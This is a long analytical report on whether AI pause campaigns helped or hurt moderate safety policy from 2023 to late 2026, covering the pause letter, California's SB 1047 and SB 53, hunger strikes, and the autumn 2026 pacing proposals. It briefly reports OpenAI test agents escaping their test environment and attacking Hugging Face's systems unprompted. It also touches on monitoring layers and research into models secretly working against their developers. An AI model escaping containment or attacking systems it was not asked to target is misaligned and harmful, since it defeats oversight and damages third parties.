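The dates suggest that campaigners did not simply frighten governments into funding AI safety. Britain announced its taskforce in mid-March 2023, about a week before the pause letter and before PauseAI existed. The government initially wanted the taskforce to help build a British AI industry as well as to make AI safe. The letter can't have produced the original plan, but it may have influenced the amount of funding, which ministers announced in April, or the taskforce's later focus on safety. METR also predates the letter. It began in 2022 as a team at another non-profit,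 and that team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it.

### Why both rose together

Better AI models could have caused all of this growth, just as they could have led governments to act even without the pause letter. In that case, money for moderates and support for a pause would have risen together even if neither affected the other. Haines faced a similar problem, because the injustice that led some people to become militants also led others to donate.

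Changes in donors' wealth add to the difficulty. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, then nearly tripled in 2023. Other donors to AI safety own shares in AI companies, so they grow richer as AI improves.

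The influence could also run from moderates to radicals. Safety researchers had argued for years that advanced AI might cause human extinction, and pause campaigners based much of their case on those arguments. If foundations paid for that research and its publicity, funding for moderates may have helped create the pause campaigns.

### A more informative comparison

Comparing a donor's giving to AI safety with its giving to other causes is one way to remove the effect of wealth. In a hypothetical example, a foundation gives $50 million a year each to AI safety and pandemic prevention, then raises these to $90 million and $75 million after a large pause campaign. If the two causes would otherwise have grown equally, general growth accounts for $25 million of the increase for AI safety, but alarm about new models could still account for the other $15 million. A researcher would have to repeat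 the comparison for several campaigns, some soon after the release of a major model and some during quiet periods. If the extra money followed campaigns in both cases, the campaigns would be a more plausible cause.

Grandy and Hiatt could learn more about dams than Haines could about civil rights because they had hundreds of similar decisions with different mixes of opponents. They could also measure delay. If they had counted only refusals, they would have found almost nothing, because only 5% of the applications ended in withdrawal or rejection, according to Walton College's *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest*.

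For AI, the closest equivalent would be individual funding decisions. Foundations could open their records of applications from evaluation groups, including rejected ones, with the date and reason for each decision. If donors had written that they wanted a respectable alternative to the protesters, that would be direct evidence for Haines's explanation. The rejections matter just as much, because a list of grants would not show that a foundation had avoided the whole field after a blockade. Evaluators could add the times a lab refused them access to a model, which their financial accounts would not show.

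## How governments and labs responded to pause campaigns, 2023 to mid-2026

Governments explain their decisions in public more often than foundations do. Political scientists use speeches, veto messages and legislators' letters in process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes this method as examining evidence that can help distinguish one explanation of an event from its rivals. Failing a "hoop test" rules an explanation out. For example, if a government decided to fund safety tests before anyone had called for a pause, the call can't be the reason. "Smoking gun" evidence, such as a minister's memo recommending safety tests as a way to avoid a halt, nearly proves an explanation. The lack of such a memo would only slightly weaken the explanation, since few ministers would write one.

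For AI, we need to know what pause campaigners asked for, what moderates got, whether decision-makers mentioned the campaigners, and what else could explain the result.

### The pause letter and the policies of autumn 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major lab stopped, and Meyer's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google barely responded.

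Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the companies to stop. He said in China Daily (2023) that a key goal was to "mainstream the conversation" about regulation. If so, the institute made a radical demand partly to get moderate proposals discussed. But Tegmark said this after the labs had ignored the letter, when he had a reason to describe its aims modestly.

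The White House seemed to feel little pressure. Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, doubted there was "a single plug" to pull, according to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023). Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, said guidance from the previous autumn already addressed some of the letter's concerns, TechTarget reported. When a journalist asked about a warning from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that everyone would die without an indefinite pause, she and others in the room chuckled, according to The Independent.

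Officials became more active that spring. VentureBeat noted that Biden spoke about the risks of AI nearly a week after the letter. In May, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of labs including OpenAI and Anthropic (The White House, 2023). *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) listed White House meetings, congressional hearings and a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act among the events that had followed the institute's letter.

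Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks* mentions the letter alongside other developments from the same months: the race between companies that ChatGPT had set off, fears about misinformation and jobs, and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to speak about the dangers of AI. In October, Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs and share safety test results. The order does not mention the pause letter, but executive orders rarely name campaigners, so the omission shows little about whether the letter influenced it.

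The evidence about Britain is better because Prime Minister Rishi Sunak explained his reasons at length. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about the risk of extinction and argued that leaders had to act when the biggest developers gave such warnings. He then announced an institute to test new models. He did not mention the pause letter or a pause. He was citing moderates, since the sentence he quoted contains no demand to stop development and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed it.

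The pause letter might still have helped indirectly by making lab leaders more comfortable signing a bare warning two months later. But according to the letter, top labs already acknowledged the risks, so at least some lab leaders did not need it to make them say so.

Moderates got government testing from Sunak, but no law compelling companies to cooperate. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because it valued innovation and because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

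The clearest sign of a positive flank effect comes from the European Parliament. In April 2023, twelve members working on the AI Act published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They rejected the pause letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed with its "core message" that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised to write rules for foundation models, the large systems that developers adapt to many tasks, and asked President Biden and the president of the European Commission to hold a summit. The signatories came from parties ranging from the Greens to the conservative right, and included both of the parliament's lead negotiators on the act.

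These legislators discussed a radical demand, declined it, and offered a moderate rule in the same document. This is very strong evidence that the letter influenced the political agenda, but much weaker evidence that the rule would not have existed without it. The legislators also wrote that rapid advances in AI over the previous year had made them reconsider their work. One of the lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but "another signal" that the subject needed attention, according to Fox News. National governments had already agreed in December 2022 that the act should cover general-purpose AI, so the letter probably made an existing proposal more urgent.

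### California's two safety bills

No such document links pause campaigns to events in California. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to have a way to shut their models down. Developers who failed to take those precautions would have been liable if their technology caused such harm. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, which was moderate in that companies could have kept building more capable models.

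The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to a legal summary by Maria Bustamante. In August Wiener weakened it on the industry's advice, dropping a proposed regulatory division and a penalty for perjury. The Assembly, the lower house, then passed it by 48 to 16, and the senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9. Senate votes against the bill rose from one to nine even though it now required less, so the industry's campaign against it that summer may have had some effect.

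The companies objected mainly on economic grounds. Meta told legislators that the bill would deter innovation, and Google said it would make California an unattractive place to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI warned in its own letter that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made a different argument in a letter that did not mention a pause (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She thought the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. She also objected that there were no standard tests yet to show whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, and that liability for other people's misuse would discourage companies from releasing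 open models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill applied to models according to their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He argued that small, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security while holding back innovation. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

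Newsom rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not dismiss the danger as science fiction or warn that the bill was a step towards a halt, as he might have done if pause campaigns had discredited the bill in his eyes.

Newsom spoke more bluntly about competition before the veto. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he told a technology conference, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He added that he was considering which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He also spoke there of a responsibility to address "some of those more extreme concerns", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

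Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose better rules. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047 and whose AI start-up had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, reporting of dangerous incidents and whistleblower protections. Wiener turned those recommendations into a new bill, SB 53.

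| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main duties | Take precautions against catastrophic harm; be able to shut models down | Publish safety plans; report critical incidents to the state |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | Yes, if the developer had neglected required precautions | No new liability of this kind |
| Anthropic's position | Qualified support | Endorsed it |
| Assembly vote | 48–16 | 57–7 |
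| Final senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |
| Governor | Vetoed it | Signed it |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as "much narrower" than the earlier bill and "very light-touch". Wiener discussed the bill with a technology trade group, and Anthropic gave technical help, according to the San Francisco Public Press. When Newsom signed it, he said it balanced protecting communities with helping the industry thrive (KQED, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*).

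Legislators and companies accepted a mild bill, SB 53, after fighting a stronger one. The industry reacted differently mostly because Wiener had removed liability from his proposal. Even if the stronger bill also made SB 53 look more acceptable by contrast, it came from the same moderates, not from pause campaigners. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, one of the stronger bill's sponsors called SB 53 a "weaker sequel", so moderates gained a law but gave up much of what they had originally wanted in it.

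### How opponents used the "doomer" label

Some opponents of SB 1047 attacked the people behind it as "doomers", slang for people who expect AI to destroy humanity. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published by From the New World, referred to the "Doomer-backed Center for AI Safety" and accused Wiener of serving billionaires with unscientific fears. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Dean Ball described Wiener as defending the position of effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement whose donors fund a lot of AI safety research.

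Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, links moderates to radicals most thoroughly in *2024*, an article in Techdirt. It discusses the Center for AI Safety and SB 1047 alongside PauseAI, Stop AI, a proposal for a 20-year pause, and a call for governments to be willing to bomb rogue data centres, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Weiss-Blatt argues that these groups and people frightened politicians in 2023 and caused a backlash in 2024, citing the veto of SB 1047 as the main American example.

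The article is good evidence that some opponents lumped the groups together, but weaker evidence that this defeated the bill. Weiss-Blatt also reports that strict liability rules surprised academics and start-up founders and drove them into a coalition against the bill. They had reason to object whatever they thought of its sponsors.

The Center for AI Safety would probably have attracted the label even without PauseAI, because it had organised the statement on extinction. Its lobbying arm tried to distance SB 1047 from the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Moderates find it harder to disown an argument they helped make famous than another group's blockade. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the lobbying arm, told KQED that people could support the bill without believing that an AI would wake up and kill everyone, because AI could also help hackers or foreign states attack infrastructure,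 or help design biological weapons.

Association with the pause letter could also be useful. Elon Musk, who had signed it, later endorsed SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, called his the most exciting endorsement because opponents had been presenting the bill as Democratic over-regulation. Musk's wealth and role in the technology industry probably mattered more than his signature, but having signed evidently did not make him an embarrassing ally.

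Attacks on moderates continued after SB 53 became law. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately suggested that some safety advocates were serving their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that safety groups saw the remarks as an attempt to intimidate critics.

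Industry figures had by then begun to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It promised to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose others, according to Transformer. The network seems more likely to have been a response to the prospect of state regulation than to the prospect of a halt. It began a year after the fight over SB 1047, while SB 53 was before the legislature, and before that autumn's hunger strikes and superintelligence statement.

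### The Senate vote on state AI laws

Congress nearly barred California from enforcing SB 53 three months before Newsom signed it. Republicans had added a ban of up to ten years on enforcing most state AI laws to a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the ban.

Moderates in AI safety had opposed the ban and got what they wanted. Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, gives most of the credit to populist conservatives, especially the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn had worried that the ban would stop states from protecting children and musicians. PauseAI also campaigned against it, but Leicht writes that its contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's.

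Leicht opposes building a popular AI safety movement, so he has a reason to play down PauseAI's part. But other facts support him. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had asked Congress to reject the ban, and state governments had an interest in keeping their powers. PauseAI's protest in London that summer attracted only a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. Fewer senators had to be persuaded than the margin suggests, because once the ban was certain to fail, even its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it.

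Leicht also concludes that a larger pause movement might have made moderates lose the vote. He argues that senators listened because they believed opposition to the ban was spontaneous. If safety donors had first paid for a movement among conservatives, the ban's supporters could have dismissed the calls to senators' offices as the work of paid organisers. This is plausible, but the vote can't confirm it because no senator faced that situation. Paid organising also did not stop legislators from acting in other disputes, including those in which companies paid for the lobbying.

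The result shows that moderates can gain from allies who are neither moderate nor part of AI safety. Bannon helped defend the states' right to pass mild rules before he signed the Future of Life Institute's statement in October 2025, which made the much more radical demand of a prohibition on superintelligence. The vote therefore can't have been a response to that demand.

The victory was also incomplete, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

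### The superintelligence statement, the hunger strikes and the OpenAI lockdown

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement asked for more than its 2023 letter and had a broader coalition behind it. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures soon afterwards. By mid-2026, however, no government had adopted the prohibition the statement called for, and no officials seem to have responded as European legislators did in 2023, when they rejected the institute's demand in a letter but offered something milder. Those legislators replied within weeks and were already negotiating a law they could amend. In Washington, there was no such bill for the 2025 statement to influence, and the government wanted fewer rules.

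Protesters tried to pressure the labs directly. On September 1, 2025, Guido Reichstadter, who had recently left Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices. He called on the company's managers and staff to stop work immediately and help repair the harm he believed they had done. He took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, followed with a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and activists in India also took part.

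Trazzi told Transformer that one-day protests did not work, and that campaigners had to get attention by coming every day and "actually being annoying". The strikes attracted reporters from The Verge and Business Insider, but Farahn Morgan writes that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded. There is no sign that either company offered evaluators or safety researchers anything to end the strikes.

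The bargaining model would predict this if the labs saw no risk that the protests would lead to a halt. Even the largest British protest by early 2026, a march past AI companies' offices in London, drew about 300 people at its peak. That was far more than PauseAI's protest the previous summer, but too few to worry a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Labs may also have ignored the hunger strikers because a public concession would have encouraged more hunger strikes.

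The lockdown at OpenAI's San Francisco offices in November 2025 is the episode most likely to have hurt moderates, because it linked a campaign for a halt to a possible threat of violence. According to Farahn Morgan, it began with a dispute inside Stop AI. Sam Kirchner, one of the group's founders, was frustrated that its message was growing less radical. He asked for access to its money, and when the group refused, he allegedly hit its leader, Matthew Hall, several times. Hall said Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but Stop AI expelled him, and he disappeared.

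A member of Stop AI then called the police to warn that Kirchner might be a danger to people working at AI labs, and OpenAI locked down its offices. Stop AI members said they knew of no specific threat. The group restated its commitment to nonviolence, and PauseAI condemned Kirchner's actions and denied any link to him. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, urged activists to stop claiming that AI might kill everyone by 2027. Kirchner was still missing three months later.

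PauseAI thus took the role that moderates had in the Austrian experiment, where distancing from radicals raised support. Evaluators had no connection with Stop AI to deny, but a security guard or an executive at OpenAI might have become warier of outsiders who talk about catastrophic risk. If so, the lab might have admitted fewer of them to its offices or given them less access to its models. There appears to be no public evidence that either happened, or that any legislator cited the lockdown as a reason to oppose testing. But labs rarely publish their reasons for refusing access, so some harm to moderates could have gone unrecorded.

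### Why America and Europe reversed some of the early gains

Moderates lost some of their 2023 gains in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. If pause campaigns had caused a delayed backlash, it would probably appear in reversals like this one.

The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order because it "hinders AI Innovation" and, in the party's view, imposed left-wing ideas on developers. The New York Review of Books cites the platform's section on cryptocurrency and AI to explain why some technology magnates backed Trump. New presidents also commonly repeal orders issued by a predecessor from the other party. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and contrasted it with building and competing. He was criticizing concern about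 safety in general, which includes the moderates' concern.

European politicians had also begun to worry about competitiveness. Gabriele Mazzini, the AI Act's main author, told Bloomberg that the law might have set "the regulatory bar" too high. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a 2024 report on the European economy that regulation particularly burdened young technology companies. Weiss-Blatt cites both men as evidence of a backlash against doomers, but in the quoted remarks they complain about legal uncertainty and the difficulty of expanding a business.

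The EU eventually postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models, which the twelve legislators had promised after the pause letter, had already begun to apply in August 2025. If European officials had been reacting against the pause campaign, they would more likely have postponed these rules first, because they were the most closely connected to it.

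Across these cases, officials who rejected or weakened safety rules talked mainly about cost, innovation and competition. When they objected to safety advocates' arguments, they usually called the risks hypothetical. The bipartisan House task force on AI, for example, advised Congress in December 2024 not to burden developers without "clear, demonstrable risk". Many moderates warn about the same unproven risks, so they would face this objection even if nobody had proposed a pause.

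Officials may not state all their reasons publicly. One who thinks safety advocates are cranks, for example, may prefer to talk about jobs. Leicht reports that senior people in the Trump administration track who funds AI safety groups and readily dismiss advice from groups linked to the field's main donors. If this is right, guilt by association through shared funding could harm a policy institute that had never spoken to a protester, and a statement condemning blockades would not help.

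| Episode | Effect on moderates | Strength of the evidence | Strongest rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European rules for foundation models, 2023 | Positive | Moderate: legislators cited the pause letter and offered a milder rule | Work on such rules had already begun, and ChatGPT made them urgent |
| American order and British institute, 2023 | Possibly positive | Weak: the letter came first, but Sunak cited a moderate statement | New AI models and warnings from lab leaders |
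| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | Possibly negative | Weak: opponents used the "doomer" label, but Newsom gave other reasons | Fear of losing AI companies, and objections to the bill's design |
| Signing of SB 53, 2025 | No clear effect | Weak: officials compared it with SB 1047, not with a pause | Wiener dropped the provisions the industry disliked most |
| Senate vote on state AI laws, 2025 | Little or none from pause groups | Moderate: Leicht's account fits the small size of the pause groups | Populist conservatives and state governments |
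| Superintelligence statement and hunger strikes, 2025 | No visible effect | Weak: few officials or labs responded publicly | The American government opposed new rules, and the protests were small |
| OpenAI lockdown, 2025 | Possibly negative | Very weak: any loss of access would probably be private | Labs already had commercial and security reasons to limit access |
| American and European reversals, 2025–2026 | No clear effect | Moderate: officials cited innovation, cost and competition | A change of government in Washington, and Europe's weak technology sector |

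## Autumn 2026: resignations, the pacing proposal and the backlash

Between July and December 2026, the heads of several leading AI labs called for slower development, President Trump signed a safety accord with six companies, and outside evaluators began to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Pause campaigners had spent three years demanding far more. If demanding a halt can make moderate proposals acceptable, the effect should be visible in these events, and the dates are the first thing to check.

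| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 21 | OpenAI and Hugging Face disclose that OpenAI's test agents escaped and attacked outside computers |
| July 23 | Two members of Congress introduce AI safety bills |
| July 28 | More than 1,000 lab employees ask for the means to slow AI development |
| September 3 | Senator Sanders proposes a ban on superintelligence |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
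| September 12 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes pacing |
| September 29 | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces employee-like access for METR |
| November 16 | OpenAI announces a pilot with four outside assessors |
| Late November | Protesters hold a hunger strike outside Anthropic |
| November 30 | Britain proposes the Manchester Compact |

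### The Hugging Face incident and the July statement

In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. More than 1,200 agents took part, according to *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review.

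Two days after the disclosure, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. He was unusually clear about his reason, which was an accident at a lab. His press release described the break-in and said the danger from advanced models was "no longer theoretical." The same day, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act.

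The lab employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed on July 28. It had 1,134 signatures at its release (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice president for AI safety. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Since no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

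Sam Altman said on a podcast the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that he connected this to the escaped models, which he said raised long-term questions for the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement.

Lab leaders had therefore accepted the idea of pacing five weeks before Sanders proposed his ban and six weeks before Coxon resigned, so the louder calls of September can't explain a position they already held in July. Earlier campaigns could have contributed. The marchers who asked lab heads that July to promise a conditional pause were, like the signatories, trying to solve the problem that no lab will stop alone. But people who build these systems could also see the problem for themselves. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who signed,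 wrote that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock" even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities.

### Coxon's resignation and the Sanders–Casar bill

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first and largest stage of model training. On September 8 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

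*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

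By September 25, Coxon's posts had 173 million views, according to Johnston, and AI had become much more important to voters. Coxon was not a pause campaigner, though. His language was as stark as the campaigners', but Stanciuc's account of his argument contains no demand for a halt. He also had the credibility of someone who had just left a lab. If his resignation helped moderates, PauseAI and Stop AI could claim little credit, because an insider had drawn the attention to AI risk.

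The clearest radical demand of the autumn came from Congress, where Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The magazine objected that the list of traits would cover systems people already use.

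### What Amodei proposed

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that labs must pace their work because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

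His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading lab gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without the government's help.
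3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and to find ways of verifying them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other labs. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The proposal is moderate by PauseAI's standards, but it goes well beyond what moderates had won in California with SB 53.

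### What the other lab leaders agreed to

Altman called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. Elon Musk of xAI also supported the proposal. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the proposal's direction was correct but parts of it needed more thought. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent evaluators but added that companies should spread AI's benefits faster.

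Almost all of this support was for the first step, which slows nobody down by itself. An evaluator inside a lab can report how fast the lab's work is progressing, but the labs or their governments would have to agree on a limit to slow it down. China's foreign ministry responded to the essay by accusing American organisations of "fearmongering", and White reports that China had no plans to slow down.

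OpenAI's version of the first step was also smaller than Altman had promised. On November 16, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each gets the access its own assessment requires. Apollo, for example, has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

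Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge.

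### Whether calls for a halt made pacing look reasonable

On the positive reading, Sanders and the pause campaigns took an extreme position, which let lab leaders present outside evaluation as the sensible middle. No decision-maker appears to have said this publicly. Amodei came closest to discussing it, but he attributed his change of mind to the models themselves. He wrote that the 2023 proposals to pause or slow AI "made little sense back then", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

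A chief executive who needs the White House's help has good reason not to credit PauseAI, so his silence about it proves little. His stated reasons are better evidence, because they match Lieu's reasons in July and Altman's remarks on the podcast, both made when there was no surge of public alarm to respond to.

Amodei described Anthropic as seeking "a middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly. He could have drawn this contrast without an organised pause campaign, because he wrote that he and his co-founders had grappled with the choice since the company began in 2021, two years before the pause letter.

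Events between July and September are better evidence for the positive reading. In July, Amodei signed a request for the government to act, and in September he committed his own company to something specific. By then, METR had published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident in late August, students had occupied OpenAI's lobbying office, Sanders had proposed his ban, and Coxon had resigned. Any of these could have made a public commitment more attractive. Coxon's resignation came closest, four days before Amodei published his plan. A plan this detailed probably took longer than that to prepare, so the resignation may have influenced when he published more than what he proposed.

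Bargaining pressure explains the commitment less well. The labs adopted voluntary measures, as labs that feared a forced halt would, but a halt was not close. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports a general consensus that Washington would not act quickly. A White House official told her that companies that thought the situation so dire could "throttle their models" themselves.

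Amodei also asked for laws that would make a halt easier to enforce, so a lab worried about a halt should oppose them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

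Amodei may also have had a commercial motive. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead in the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Limits that bind every lab could protect the leader. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, and either motive would lead to the same essay.

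The radicals may have borrowed from the moderates. Casar, a sponsor of the most sweeping AI bill in Congress, said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Lab employees had warned about the same danger in a moderate statement in July. Casar may have taken this more attainable goal from their statement or arrived at it independently.

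On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI, as the Prime Minister's Office reports in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His Manchester Compact, which he wants to pursue when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham justified these moderate demands by warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which is again the argument of the July statement.

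The hunger strike outside Anthropic came after METR had started working inside the company and OpenAI had announced its pilot, so it could not have produced any of the access that evaluators gained.

### The backlash and Johnston's count

A campaign against AI safety advocates began within days of Coxon's resignation. People on the technology industry's political right called them doomers, associated them with left-wing politics, and searched their funding and personal histories for embarrassing details. Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

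Johnston tried to find out who was behind the backlash. Using AI tools, he searched X for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

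All nine had been around for some time and rose sharply after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups tied to the White House or the industry, including the political network Leading the Future and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Others belonged to commentators with no known industry ties, among them a few on the left who see talk of extinction as marketing for AI companies.

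Johnston is not neutral, because he founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that investigates and criticizes AI companies. OpenAI subpoenaed the non-profit in 2025. He acknowledges that safety groups also have wealthy backers and run campaigns, but he did not count those groups' posts.

His count also can't show how common such accounts are among all critics of AI safety, because he looked for accounts that spread the attacks and then asked who owned them. Posts on the same theme in the same week don't prove coordination either, since a story with 173 million views would provoke plenty of people independently. The change he found over time is more reliable, because he compared the same accounts before and after.

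The timing is weak evidence that the demand for a ban did not provoke the backlash. If it had, the attacks should have started to climb after September 3, when Sanders made his proposal, but Johnston found that they jumped after September 8. The evidence is weak because far more people heard about Coxon than about Sanders's proposal, and the two events were only five days apart. Still, the attackers' main targets were a lab employee who had quit, a philanthropic movement and an evaluation group. The counter-mobilisation that hurt moderates was mostly against things that they, or people close to them, had said and done.

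Despite the attacks, the White House backed outside evaluation. On September 29 Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the other three layers.

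The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Three weeks after the backlash began, the White House thus endorsed one of the moderates' main ideas, although Trump had called the fear behind that idea a hoax.

### Why critics turned on METR

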